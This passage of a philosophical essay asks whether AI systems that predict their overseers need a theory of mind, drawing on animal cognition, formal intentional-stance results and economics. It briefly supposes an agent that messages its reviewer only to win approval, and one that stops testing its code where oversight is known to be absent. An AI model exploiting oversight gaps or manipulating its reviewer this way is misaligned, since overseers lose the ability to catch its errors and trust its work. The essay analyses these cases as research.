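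The feeding contests show at most that chimpanzees track what others have seen. To learn what the chimpanzees represent, researchers have to compare specific hypotheses about how the tracking works.

Butterfill describes an imaginary "behaviour reading demon", which has unlimited cognitive capacity and perfect knowledge of past behavior. It is unaware of mental states but predicts as well as any mindreader. Like the Martians who predict people from physics, the demon shows that reliable prediction doesn't logically require mindreading. But no real animal has the demon's abilities, so a psychologist doesn't have to rule out that a chimpanzee is one. The relevant question is how much real animals can learn from behavior.

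Mountain gorillas in Rwanda learn by watching one another to prepare nettles in a series of steps that keeps them from getting stung. Butterfill thinks this learning requires dividing a stream of movement into units, sorting the units into kinds and finding larger patterns among them. One way to find patterns is to notice which units usually follow which, much as a listener can pick out words in an unfamiliar language by noticing which sounds tend to occur together.

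This method works less well when the relevant events are far apart. In the misinformed condition, the rival sees the food and then loses sight of it. After an interval, the experimenter moves the food, and after another interval, the rival returns. To predict the rival's behavior from this pattern alone, a chimpanzee would have to connect events across two intervals in which almost anything could happen. Butterfill thinks evidence that chimpanzees learn to do this would be a major discovery.

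This makes pure behavior reading only slightly less plausible for chimpanzees. Butterfill assumes that animals find behavioral patterns only through general-purpose learning, but he acknowledges that little is known about this. He also cites evidence that chimpanzees can learn patterns with one such gap. The argument also relies on the misinformed condition, where the evidence from the feeding contests is weaker.

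It is even weaker evidence about AI. An agent with the folder's full log doesn't have to remember a half-finished pattern, and the log already divides events into units such as "opened" and "edited". A programmer can write the needed rule as one line that checks whether the reviewer last opened the file before or after its last edit. So even if no chimpanzee could handle the misinformed condition by behavior reading, a simple program could.

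### A minimal theory of mind

Butterfill and Apperly describe a way of predicting others that is richer than simple behavioral rules but doesn't involve attributing beliefs. They build it up from four principles:

1. Bodily movements form units directed at goals. A goal here is an outcome that such movements have produced in the past, which is partly why they occur now.
2. Someone can act on a particular object only if she has encountered it. What she encounters depends on things like distance, lighting, barriers and the direction she is facing.
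3. To succeed, she must register the object in its correct place. She registers it wherever she most recently encountered it.
4. If she registers it in the wrong place, she will act as if it were there.

The second principle is enough for the uninformed condition, because a dominant who hasn't encountered the fruit can't go and get it. The misinformed condition requires the third, because that dominant has encountered the fruit but registers it behind the wrong bag. With the fourth principle, a predictor can also work out where she will search, and can therefore pass many false-belief tests.

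Like belief, registration can be incorrect and affects what someone does, but it is only a relation between a person, an object and a place. Butterfill and Apperly say the definition could be extended to other properties, so an AI agent might record that the reviewer registers the report as having a wrong total.

Tracking what someone has registered fails when that person is mistaken about identity. In Butterfill and Apperly's example, Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore but doesn't know that Charly is Samantha. He doesn't believe that Samantha is in Baltimore, so he may keep looking for her elsewhere. But if Mitch registers Charly in Baltimore, he also registers Samantha there, because they are the same person. A predictor that uses only registration can't explain why he would keep looking.

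The same thing could happen in the shared folder. Suppose one file appears under two names, "Q3 report" and "Board copy". The reviewer has opened "Q3 report" and seen the correct total. She is then asked to approve "Board copy", which she thinks is a separate document that still has the old total. An agent that attributes beliefs can predict that she will reject it, but an agent that tracks registration predicts that she will approve it, because she has seen the correct total in that file. A rule that matches file names might also predict rejection, so the test is informative only if the agent's records identify the file itself.

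Heyes considers minimal theory of mind an exceptionally promising proposal that sets the standard for animals neither too high nor too low. But she points out that it seems to be a kind of behavior reading, because observable relations between agents, objects and places define all its main terms. Butterfill and Apperly had classified it as mindreading by appealing to Whiten's intervening variables. In the Brains discussion, Butterfill conceded that this criterion isn't sufficient, because a variable between two behaviors, such as whether an animal has eaten something, can be plainly non-mental. He still thinks registration is relevantly like a mental state, but he leaves open where the boundary is and whether it is a matter of degree.

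Butterfill compares mindreading with thinking about physical objects, which people can do with a Newtonian or an Aristotelian theory of motion. Different mindreaders may likewise use different models of the mind, each with its own characteristic errors. For an AI system that predicts its overseers, finding out which errors it makes may be more useful than deciding whether it reads minds.

### Goggles, lids and peepholes

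New situations make the best tests because, as Call and Tomasello (2008) note, behavioral rules mainly help in familiar ones. An animal can still learn a new rule during a test, so researchers should look closely at its first few attempts. Heyes describes an experiment from the early 1990s in which two chimpanzees had learned to take advice about hidden food from a trainer who was in the room when an experimenter hid it. In a new test, both trainers were present but one had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees mostly followed the trainer who could see. In the first five, however, they did no better than chance, so they had probably learned a rule about bags during the test.

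Heyes proposed a stricter test in 1998. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that differ visibly only in color, and discovers that it can see through one pair but not the other. It then meets people wearing the goggles. It has never watched anyone behave in them, so it can't have learned a rule from others' behavior. If it avoids stealing from people in the see-through pair, it may be using its own experience to work out what they can see.

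*Social Cognition* describes a version of this test that Katja Karg and colleagues ran in 2015. A chimpanzee could try to steal food from one of two boxes, but a human would remove the food if she saw the chimpanzee approach. One box had an opaque lid and the other a transparent one. When the lids were down, both looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, so it had to rely on what it already knew about the lids. In a control condition, the human was absent when the chimpanzee chose. Andrews counts this as a version of the goggles test that chimpanzees have passed. Dogs seem to do less well, according to the title of *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access*.

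Andrews doubts that passing such a test proves mindreading. A chimpanzee that has worn opaque goggles may have learned only that it couldn't do much while wearing them, and may expect the same of anyone else who wears them. *Social Cognition* raises the related possibility that the animals learned something about the lids and how things look through them, but nothing about minds.

Ravens have faced a similar test. They hide food, and other ravens steal it if they see where it is. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) first let each bird hide food next to a room containing other ravens, with the windows between the rooms either open or covered. When the windows were open, the birds finished hiding the food faster and returned less often to improve the hiding place. Each bird then learned to watch through a peephole in a window cover as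 a human hid cheese in the other room, and to go and find the cheese.

For the test, the experimenters covered the windows, opened one peephole and played recorded raven sounds in the empty room next door. The nine birds tested again hid their food faster than when the covers and peepholes were closed (*p* = 0.012) and returned less often to improve the hiding place (*p* = 0.024). No competitor was visible, so the ravens had no gaze to follow, and they had never watched another raven use a peephole.

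Bugnyar and colleagues found no significant difference between the peephole and open-window conditions, but with only nine birds and a *p* of 0.08 for the time taken, this is weak evidence that there was no difference. The ravens also didn't hide significantly more items in the part of the room that couldn't be seen through the peephole, with an average of 2.78 items there and 1.78 in view.

The results fit Whiten's criterion well, since the ravens connected an unfamiliar sign of being watched to two distinct changes in behavior. They are weaker evidence that ravens represent *seeing*. The birds had used the peephole to locate food and then take it, so they may have treated an open peephole as something that lets a nearby raven steal food. In *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, Emery and Clayton (2016) also raise the possibility that ravens simulate other minds instead of theorizing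 about them.

Heyes had already proposed a control that would help here. Researchers would teach one group of birds that rivals take the food they could have seen, and teach another group the reverse. If the birds attribute seeing to rivals, the first group should learn faster. The peephole study had no such comparison. Heyes also wants researchers to repeat experiments with inanimate objects in place of rivals, because general processes of attention and memory can produce behaviour that looks like mindreading. She calls this "submentalising".

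Heyes's best example comes from a study of false belief. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed apes films in which a man in a green shirt watched someone in a gorilla suit hide a brick in one of two boxes. After the man left, the costumed figure moved the brick to the other box and then took it away. When the man came back, the apes tended to look first at the box where he had last seen the brick. In *Apes Submentalise*, Heyes suggests that the green shirt may have reminded the apes where the brick was when they last saw that color. If a film with colored shapes in place of the actors produced the same eye movements, that would favor her explanation. In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported that great apes use their own experience to anticipate what someone will do in a false-belief test.

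### A record of what the reviewer last read

Suppose an AI agent stores the version of the report that the reviewer last opened, and predicts rejection if that version had a wrong total. Povinelli and Vonk would call this behavior reading, since the agent uses a learned rule to predict the verdict from a recorded event. It would meet Whiten's criterion for mindreading if messages, minutes and conversations could change the record, as well as the folder's log, and the agent used the record to predict many things the reviewer might do. If only the log can change the record and the agent uses it only to predict verdicts, a single rule linking the log to verdicts would do the same job.

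Zawidzki could accept all those connections and still say that the record is about her access to information. Andrews might doubt that this differs from a record about her knowledge if the agent would use both in the same ways. For Butterfill, the record tracks what she believes about the total as long as she usually believes what she last read. Whether it also represents her belief is a separate question. The record comes close to what Butterfill and Apperly define as registration. If it is no more than that, the agent will make the wrong prediction about the file with two names.

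Heyes's control with inanimate objects is easy to adapt. Suppose a screen in the company's lobby displays the report and keeps showing the version it last loaded. An agent could predict what the screen will show from the same kind of record it keeps for the reviewer. If it treats the screen and the reviewer alike in every situation, there is little reason to think that the record is about a mind. But the reviewer, unlike the screen, may suspect that her version is out of date and look for a newer one. An agent that expects this needs to know more than what she last read.

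## Can every predictable system be described as having beliefs and goals?

An agent can predict what the screen in the company's lobby will show without attributing a belief to anything. Someone could also say that the screen believes the version it last loaded is current and wants to display the current version, and this description would always predict the display correctly. If every predictable system can be described this way, we can describe anyone who predicts overseers as predicting believers, and the collapse claim is only trivially true.

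### A goal for every fixed rule

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that descriptions of systems as having beliefs and goals are very easy to find. The proof starts from a *transducer*, a mathematical object that gives an output, possibly at random, takes in an input and then becomes another transducer for the next step. A transducer describes how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs and leaves out the system's internals. When the inputs are observations and the outputs are actions, the transducer is a *policy*.

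A *teleo-environment* takes in a policy's actions and returns observations. At each step, it also gives a signal of either "success" or "nothing", which the system doesn't see. A policy is *optimal* for a teleo-environment if no other policy is more likely to achieve success at least once, and *uniquely optimal* if every other policy is less likely to. McGregor and colleagues read the teleo-environment as a description of beliefs and goals. The system acts as if it believed its surroundings worked like the teleo-environment and wanted success, whatever its real surroundings are like.

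They show that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same action.

Suppose a reviewer sees only reports with a right total, which she accepts, and reports with a wrong total, which she rejects. We can build a teleo-environment around her rule by slightly simplifying the construction in the proof. Each kind of report arrives half the time. As long as she has never broken her rule, each report brings success with probability 3/4. Once she breaks it, she enters what McGregor and colleagues call the "doom" environment, where no report ever brings success.

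If she keeps to her rule, the probability that she is still without success after *n* reports is (1/4)ⁿ, so she is certain to succeed eventually. A reviewer who accepts everything succeeds only if success comes before the first wrong total. Her probability *p* satisfies p = ½(¾ + ¼p), which gives 3/7. The same construction works for any other fixed rule, however foolish:

| What the reviewer does | Success if the environment is built around checking totals | Success if it is built around accepting everything |
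|---|---|---|
| Accepts right totals, rejects wrong ones | 1 | 3/7 |
| Accepts everything | 3/7 | 1 |
| Rejects everything | 3/7 | 0 |
| Rejects right totals, accepts wrong ones | 0 | 3/7 |

Policies that change over time also do worse. A reviewer might check totals perfectly, except that she would accept a wrong one if it came tenth. Her chance of succeeding would be about two in a million lower than a perfect checker's, which is enough to make perfect checking the only optimal policy.

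Suppose a reviewer accepts 97% of reports at random. Her probability of success in any teleo-environment is an average of the probabilities for deterministic policies, so at least one of those policies does at least as well as hers. No teleo-environment therefore makes her policy the only optimal one. She still has a trivial description, because no policy can succeed in the doom environment, which makes every policy optimal there.

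The result assumes that the policy is compared with all others, and it can fail when limited memory rules some of them out. Suppose a driver wants the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether she has passed the first. If she turns off at each exit with probability *p*, she succeeds with probability p(1 − p). This is highest when *p* is ½, so choosing at random is uniquely optimal for a driver with no memory.

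In general, many teleo-environments fit the same policy. The reviewer who checks totals may want customers to receive correct figures, or she may want a bonus that she thinks depends on catching errors. Or she may want wrong totals to reach customers and believe that the "accept" and "reject" buttons are swapped. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024), calls this part of the theory "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it is an obstacle to telling agents from other systems by their behavior.

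Requiring the attributed beliefs to respond sensibly to evidence doesn't rule out the silly descriptions, because even the beliefs we attribute to a screen can change rationally. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any history, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, conditioning on what the system has observed and done and on the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded, since its further actions wouldn't matter if it had.

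This makes one version of the collapse claim almost trivially true, but the construction can't help anyone predict the reviewer, because we must already know what she would do after every history to build an environment that punishes every departure from her rule. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet be used to judge which attributions are better than others. They suspect it will rarely, if ever, be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does.

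### The same conduct with opposite wishes

A teleo-environment combines beliefs and goals in one object. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) instead separates what a person wants from how she chooses. A reward function R scores each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns any reward function into a policy, and includes all of her skill, biases and mistakes. The pair (*p*, R) fits her policy π if *p*(R) = π.

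Every reward function fits some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π regardless. The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. But three absurd pairs are among the simplest:

- a planner that always does what the person does, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else
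- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.

A planner and reward function that fit the policy cannot be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. Each absurd pair is close to this minimum complexity because it adds only a few lines of code to the policy.

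Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible pair of planner and reward from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back, the policy stays the same and the program is barely longer. The original pair describes the reviewer as wanting correct reports and pursuing them competently, while the reversed pair describes her as wanting faulty reports and picking the worst available means at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

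They also argue, less formally, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. They conclude that observation alone isn't enough to choose well, and that we also need assumptions about what people tend to want or how rational they are.

The ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting verdicts because all the pairs give the same forecasts, just as the reviewers in the planning models always acted the same way despite their different beliefs and priorities. An AI that only predicts a reviewer can attribute the wrong wishes to her and still be correct, but one that tries to do what she wants could go badly wrong. A perfect record of predictions is therefore weak evidence that an AI represents what its overseers want.

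Looking inside a system may help distinguish between explanations that fit its behavior equally well. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him and judge from his confident manner that she will lose. Her actions so far fit both explanations, but her reasoning depends on the cards in the first and on Bob's behavior in the second. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing what the variables in her reasoning stand for.

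### Restating a theory without its mental terms

We can also do the reverse and turn a theory about beliefs into statements about observable behavior. The logician William Craig found a general method for doing this, which the philosopher Carl Hempel discussed in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958).

Suppose we have a theory on which the reviewer believes whatever she last heard about the total, and rejects a report if she believes its total is wrong. "Believes" is a theoretical term, and "heard" and "rejects" are observational terms. Many of the theory's consequences contain only observational terms, such as "If she hears on Monday that the total is wrong and hears nothing more, she rejects the report on Tuesday." A mechanical procedure can list all of these consequences one by one.

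Craig's method turns each sentence in the list into an axiom of a new theory by repeating it, joined by "and", as many times as its place in the list, so the seventeenth consequence is stated seventeen times. Because of this repetition, anyone can check whether a given sentence is an axiom by counting the repetitions, running the procedure to that place in the list and comparing the repeated sentence with the one found there. The new theory never mentions belief, yet it has the same observable consequences as the old one.

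Hempel's dilemma is that theoretical terms seem unnecessary whether or not they connect observable events. If they don't, we don't need them, and if they do, we can state the connections directly. Hempel called this the "paradox of theorizing" in a passage that *On theory and observation (1)* (Mapping Ignorance, 2022) quotes. Applied to overseers, the dilemma favors treating oversight as dynamics, because any theory of a reviewer's mind can be replaced with one that refers only to her behavior and circumstances.

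The replacement is usually far longer, though. Craig's method turns a theory with two short laws into an endless list of ever longer axioms, even when a short observational rule would do, such as "the last message about the total decides the verdict".

The replacement also gives little guidance about new cases. If the company introduces voice messages, someone with the original theory needs to add only one law about them, because belief is an intervening variable in that theory. There is no obvious way to extend the list without that theory. Craig's method will produce the missing sentences, but only after someone adds the new law to the theory of beliefs.

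Hempel suggested that theoretical terms may be indispensable for inferences that are merely probable. Suppose a different theory contains only the claim that a reviewer who believes the total is wrong will ask for the source data, leave a comment and reject the report. This claim logically implies nothing observable, because the theory doesn't specify what produces the belief, so Craig's replacement would be empty. Yet an agent that sees the request and the comment can reasonably infer the belief and expect a rejection.

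A behavior reader can answer that it would learn directly from past cases that requests and comments come before rejections. Philosophers disagreed for years about whether Hempel's suggestion works. *Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* rejects the argument that Craig's replacement loses inductive power, but concludes that the replacement can't always preserve a theory's power to explain. If that is right, the loss matters more to a scientist who wants to understand reviewers than to an AI that only needs to predict them.

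### Bennett's unity condition

Since both translations are nearly always possible, the collapse claim requires a reason to prefer the mental description for some overseers and not others. Three tests could provide that reason. Each can be tried on an automatic test suite that checks the arithmetic in reports, a routine approver who clicks "accept" on nearly everything, and a discretionary reviewer who rejects reports with "material" errors.

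Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a "unity condition": we may explain behavior by beliefs and wants only if this groups together episodes that would otherwise have nothing relevant in common. If an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, that rule covers every case, and attributing beliefs about food adds nothing. Another animal may find food in many ways, prompted by many different sensations. Those episodes might have nothing in common except that the animal could get food and moved in a way likely to get it. To allow for mistakes, Bennett also includes situations that closely resemble ones in which the animal could get food.

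The test suite doesn't meet this condition. Each test has its own fixed trigger, and the suite will pass a thoroughly misleading report whose rows add up. Most of the routine approver's clicks don't meet it either, because they are the same response to the same kind of stimulus. Her rare rejections might meet it, if the only thing the rejected requests have in common is that they would have done harm.

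Suppose the discretionary reviewer rejects a report over a $12 error because the customer will copy the figure into a tax return. She also calls another report's author about a missing risk, and rewrites a true but misleading headline in a third. These episodes have little in common except that a customer could have been misled and she did something likely to prevent it. They meet Bennett's condition well. The condition is a matter of degree, but Bennett thinks some things, including thermostats, don't meet it at all.

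We can apply the same condition to an AI agent that predicts her. Bennett asks what would show that a monkey giving an alarm call wants its companions to *believe* there is a leopard nearby, rather than just to climb a tree. The monkey would also have to call when its companions could use the information in other ways. Similarly, if an agent tells the reviewer about a corrected total only when doing so makes her more likely to click "accept", it may be aiming only at the click. If it also tells her when she is about to email a customer or brief her manager, the common factor in its messages is that she can use the information. That would be evidence about the agent, which the reviewer's behavior can't provide.

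### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In the paper's example, a rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate it with a mouse on ice, which moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone changes the 0.9 to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will choose left. The mouse must have a chance to learn, perhaps over repeated trials, because its failure to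 respond to a hidden change in a single trial would prove nothing.

Suppose the company rewires its software so that reports that fail the tests go to customers and reports that pass stay behind. The test suite would still fail reports with wrong totals, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But its engineers would rewrite it if they knew, so the suite and its engineers together do adapt. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat and its designers. They also say that trained AI models whose parameters no longer change generally aren't agents by this definition, although the training process is. A fixed grader may therefore not count as an agent, even though the developers who maintain it do.

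The routine approver shows why the mouse must have a chance to learn. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command, but this doesn't show that they would fail the adaptation test, because people can't adapt to a change they haven't noticed. If you told them that clicking "approve" would now delete their files, they would almost certainly stop. So someone whose habit is too uniform to meet Bennett's condition can still pass the adaptation test easily. An AI can predict the routine approver from her habit until she learns that approval has different consequences.

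The test can also help reveal what the discretionary reviewer wants. Suppose the company starts correcting all totals automatically before customers see them, and tells her. If she cares mainly about customers, she will let more wrong totals through, but if she mainly fears blame, she may stay strict until the company also stops recording who accepted each report. Kenton and colleagues use the results of such interventions to identify which variables in a system are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

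The result about teleo-environments still holds, because news of a change is one more input, and a policy that covers every possible piece of news is optimal for some contrived environment. But that environment has to specify her response to each piece of news separately. If we suppose she wants to protect customers, we can work out her response to news she has never received.

### Economy of description

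Perhaps we should attribute beliefs and goals only when doing so shortens the description of a system's behavior. Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a similar definition of agents, which Kenton and colleagues criticize on two grounds. First, compression is impossible when a system has very few options. The two-input reviewer, for example, can follow only four fixed rules if she ignores past reports, so two bits (the answers to two yes-or-no questions) identify her rule, and describing her wishes cannot make that shorter. Second, the definition considers only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

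A planner and a reward function together describe a policy, so they can't be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. Brevity can therefore favor a description in terms of beliefs and goals only over the alternatives that a predictor can find.

The test suite's code is exact and usually short, so a predictor that has it gains nothing by attributing wishes to the suite. Even a perfect account of the routine approver's mind could save a predictor no more than the bits it would otherwise need to record her decisions. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, so a predictor that knows only this rate needs about 0.19 bits per decision on average. For plans, which users reject 39% of the time, it needs about 0.96 bits. An account of what users want could therefore save up to about five times as many bits per plan as per permission request.

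The possible savings are larger for a discretionary reviewer. If her verdict depends on ten yes-or-no circumstances, a full table of verdicts takes 1,024 bits. Suppose each circumstance counts as a certain amount of evidence that a customer will be misled, and she rejects the report when the total passes a threshold. Ten weights and a threshold, at eight bits each, take only 88 bits.

But a bank's formula for scoring loan applications can have the same form, and nobody would say that the formula has beliefs. The case for the mental description is better if the reviewer's total also predicts her comments and emails, while news about deadlines changes only the threshold. The total then functions as a belief and the threshold as a preference. Simplicity is a reason to attribute both when a predictor can reuse each of them separately. This requires more than a short formula for one kind of verdict.

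### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

Any of these tests requires someone to choose which outcomes to consider and where the system ends. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". In their view, a measurement only shows how well a formal model fits the system. They mainly criticize a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that its behavior can be predicted well by assuming it pursues a given goal.

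In some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, behavior reveals nothing about goals. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese may behave just like one that wanders at random. If the maze contains a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, its path also shows nothing about its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard say such technical problems could easily be addressed. An experimenter can put cheese in the maze, just as the company can change what happens to a wrong total.

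Their argument about how finely to describe goals is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The discretionary reviewer may want all totals to be right, only those that customers will read, or only those that customers will read this year. Each experiment can rule out some of these goals, but we can always add a qualification that no experiment has tested.

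Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that standard measures treat one agent's choices as unaffected by anyone else's. In their example, two mice both smell cheese and watch each other move. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Oversight can involve the same regress of beliefs about beliefs, which quickly takes too much computation to model in full. This is a good reason to distrust simple measures of goal-directedness, but it doesn't show that the reviewer's goals depend on who is measuring them. Rajcic and Søgaard say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

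The choice of a system's boundaries supports their view better. The test suite fails the adaptation test on its own but passes it together with its engineers, and no experiment can settle which of the two we should ask about. Once we have chosen, though, the result is no longer up to us. Two auditors who agree on the system, the outcomes and the changes to make will also agree on whether the reviewer starts to accept more wrong totals when the company announces that it now corrects them automatically.

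## When do predictions learned from past behavior fail?

When a company announces that it now corrects every total automatically, its records of how a reviewer treated wrong totals become a poor guide to what she will do next. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated from past data often stop holding when a government changes its policy, because they partly reflect how people responded to the old policy.

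The usual example is inflation and unemployment. For years, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by accepting more inflation. But once employers and workers expect the extra inflation, they build it into prices and wages, and most of the extra jobs disappear. Many economists concluded that a model should derive people's behavior under each policy from what they want and what they can do, which is close to taking the intentional stance toward a whole economy.

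If the same is true of overseers, it supports one reading of the collapse claim, on which a predictor may not need mindreading while circumstances stay the same but can't stay reliable without it when they change.

### Two modules and a new contract

Suppose a reviewer oversees an AI agent's changes to two modules of a program. Of the changes to module A, 15% contain an error, and of the changes to module B, 6% do. Checking a change costs her 2 units of effort and always reveals an error if there is one. A missed error costs her 20. She checks a change when skipping it would cost her more on average than checking it:

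error rate × 20 > 2, or equivalently error rate > 10%.

Her expected loss from leaving a change unchecked is 3 for A and 1.2 for B, so she checks changes to A but not to B. After a year, the log contains a check for every change to A and none for B, and a predictor that relies on these frequencies has never been wrong.

Then the company signs a contract under which a missed error costs her 40. The threshold falls to 2/40, or 5%. Skipping a change to B now costs 2.4 on average, so she checks both modules. A predictor that uses the learned frequencies will still predict that she skips B until enough new cases have accumulated. A predictor that represents her stakes can predict the change on the day the company signs the contract.

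This comparison is slightly unfair, because one predictor is given the numbers 2 and 20. If it had to infer her stakes from the log, it could only narrow her threshold to between 6% and 15%. Doubling the loss from a missed error halves the threshold, to between 3% and 7.5%, and B's error rate falls within that range. If every value of the old threshold was equally likely, the probability that she will now check B is only 2/3.

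Her behavior toward another module could show whether she will check B. If she has also been checking module C, where the error rate is 11%, her old threshold was at most 11% and her new one is at most 5.5%, so she will check B. We can predict this from her behavior toward C if we model her stakes, but not if we only record how often she checks each module.

An agent can also destroy a regularity by exploiting it, which is closer to Lucas's original concern. Suppose that under the old contract, the agent learns that the overseer never checks B and stops testing its own changes there. B's error rate rises to 12%, which raises her average loss per unchecked change to 2.4, and she starts checking once she notices. A model that games its training could make the same mistake if it relies on a gap in oversight that exists only because few errors have occurred there.

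Predictions learned from past behavior can stay accurate when the stakes change. Fixed tests and random audits work the same way until someone redesigns them. A reviewer who hasn't heard about the contract will also behave as before, and so may one who clicks "accept" out of habit. If she does, a model based on her stakes would wrongly predict a change.

### More games than preferences

In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (2016), Robalino and Robson investigate when learning what others want is an advantage. In the smallest version of their model, one player chooses left or right, and a second player then chooses between two outcomes. Each game therefore has four possible outcomes, drawn at random from a larger stock. Players know what each outcome is worth to themselves but not to the other player. From time to time, a new outcome joins the stock.

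The first player is like an agent that can submit its work early or late, where the reviewer has two possible responses to each choice. Suppose submitting early leads to either the agent's best outcome or its worst, while submitting late leads to one of two outcomes in between. Submitting early is the better choice only if the reviewer prefers the agent's best outcome to the agent's worst. The agent can't work out the reviewer's preference from its own payoffs.

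The model has two kinds of player. "Naive" players treat every combination of four outcomes as a separate situation. They may play a combination perfectly after meeting it once, but in a new one they can rely only on their own payoffs. Players with a "theory of preferences" record which outcome the second player chooses from each pair, and use this record whenever the same pair appears in another game.

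Preference learners have an advantage because there are far fewer pairs of outcomes than games. When the number of outcomes grows from 100 to 101, the new outcome forms 100 new pairs, but the number of possible games rises from 100⁴ to 101⁴, an increase of about 4 million. If the players have time for 10,000 games before the next outcome is added, they can see choices from most of the new pairs but will encounter hardly any of the new games.

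More generally, adding an outcome to a stock of Z creates about Z new pairs and 4Z³ new games. Robalino and Robson let the number of games played before the next outcome grow as Z^α, so a higher α means that novelty arrives more slowly. Preference learners can keep up with the new pairs if α is greater than 1, and naive players can't keep up with the new games if α is less than 3. If players have A actions to choose from instead of two, the range is

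1 < α < A² − 1.

Robalino and Robson prove that within this range, the share of players who learn others' preferences and respond to them optimally approaches 100% in every role except the last to move, where knowing others' preferences doesn't help. Eventually, almost every game the naive players face is new to them. The counting argument shows only that preference learners *could* see enough pairs, and the harder part of the proof shows that they do. Preference learners still outcompete the naive players if learning preferences lowers their payoff by a small fixed amount in each game.

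Outside this range, they have no guaranteed advantage. If α is below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast for anyone to keep up. If α is above A² − 1, at least some naive players come to know nearly every situation they face and may do just as well. An agent that submits one kind of report under one checklist is probably in the second case, and can rely on records of past verdicts.

In the theorem, the advantage goes to predictors that split situations into reusable parts, whether or not they think of those parts as wants. So the theorem doesn't show that a changing world requires mindreading. Robalino and Robson say it is unimportant "what or whether" these players think, and that both kinds could be "zombies", philosophers' term for beings that behave like us but have no conscious experience. Their preference learners don't assume that preferences are consistent. If a reviewer has chosen x over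 y and y over z, the learners draw no conclusion about how the reviewer would choose between x and z. They have only a record of past choices, sorted by pair, which a behavior reader could also keep.

### From pairs to a ranking

Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017), in *Applying “Theory of Mind”*, add a player who assumes that the other has a consistent ranking of outcomes. This player can predict a choice between x and z without having seen one. With N outcomes, the number of example games needed to reach a given accuracy grows roughly as:

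- N⁴ for a player who learns game by game
- N² for a player who records choices from pairs
- N for a player who infers a ranking.

Doubling the number of outcomes therefore multiplies the examples needed by about 16, 4 and 2 respectively. Supporting the modest version of the collapse claim, that no feasible predictor can do without mindreading, requires a measurement like this. Here the gap in examples needed widens as situations become more varied.

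The result's implications for mindreading depend on where mindreading begins. Kimbrough and colleagues call both players who learn preferences sophisticated, but admit that this line is somewhat arbitrary and could instead fall between recording pairs and inferring a ranking. A ranking is more like a desire, because it accounts for choices that nobody has observed. If the line belongs there, the behavior reader's disadvantage is much smaller, because it needs about N² examples instead of N⁴. The result also exaggerates the disadvantage of learning game by game, because the naive players can't recognize that two games are similar, whereas most machine-learning models can.

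To test whether people learn preferences in this way, Kimbrough and colleagues had 174 students play the two-stage game for 90 rounds. Half always moved first. The games used seven outcomes, which form 21 pairs and 105 distinct games. Players saw their own earnings for each outcome and a question mark in place of the other player's. They knew that each amount they could earn always came with the same amount for the other player. For the last 60 rounds, the experimenters removed games that first movers could solve by looking only at their own earnings, for example by picking the side with the higher average.

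First movers were 9 percentage points more likely to choose correctly in games they hadn't played before if their partners' earlier choices from the relevant pairs had revealed the answer. Having played the same game before raised their success by 5 points. When they could find the answer only by assuming a consistent ranking, the gain was 4.5 points and only marginally significant. The evidence is therefore better that people reuse what they learned from pairs than that they infer a ranking. They didn't do either very reliably, since in the last 60 rounds they chose correctly only 48% of the time when the average-earnings rule favored the wrong side.

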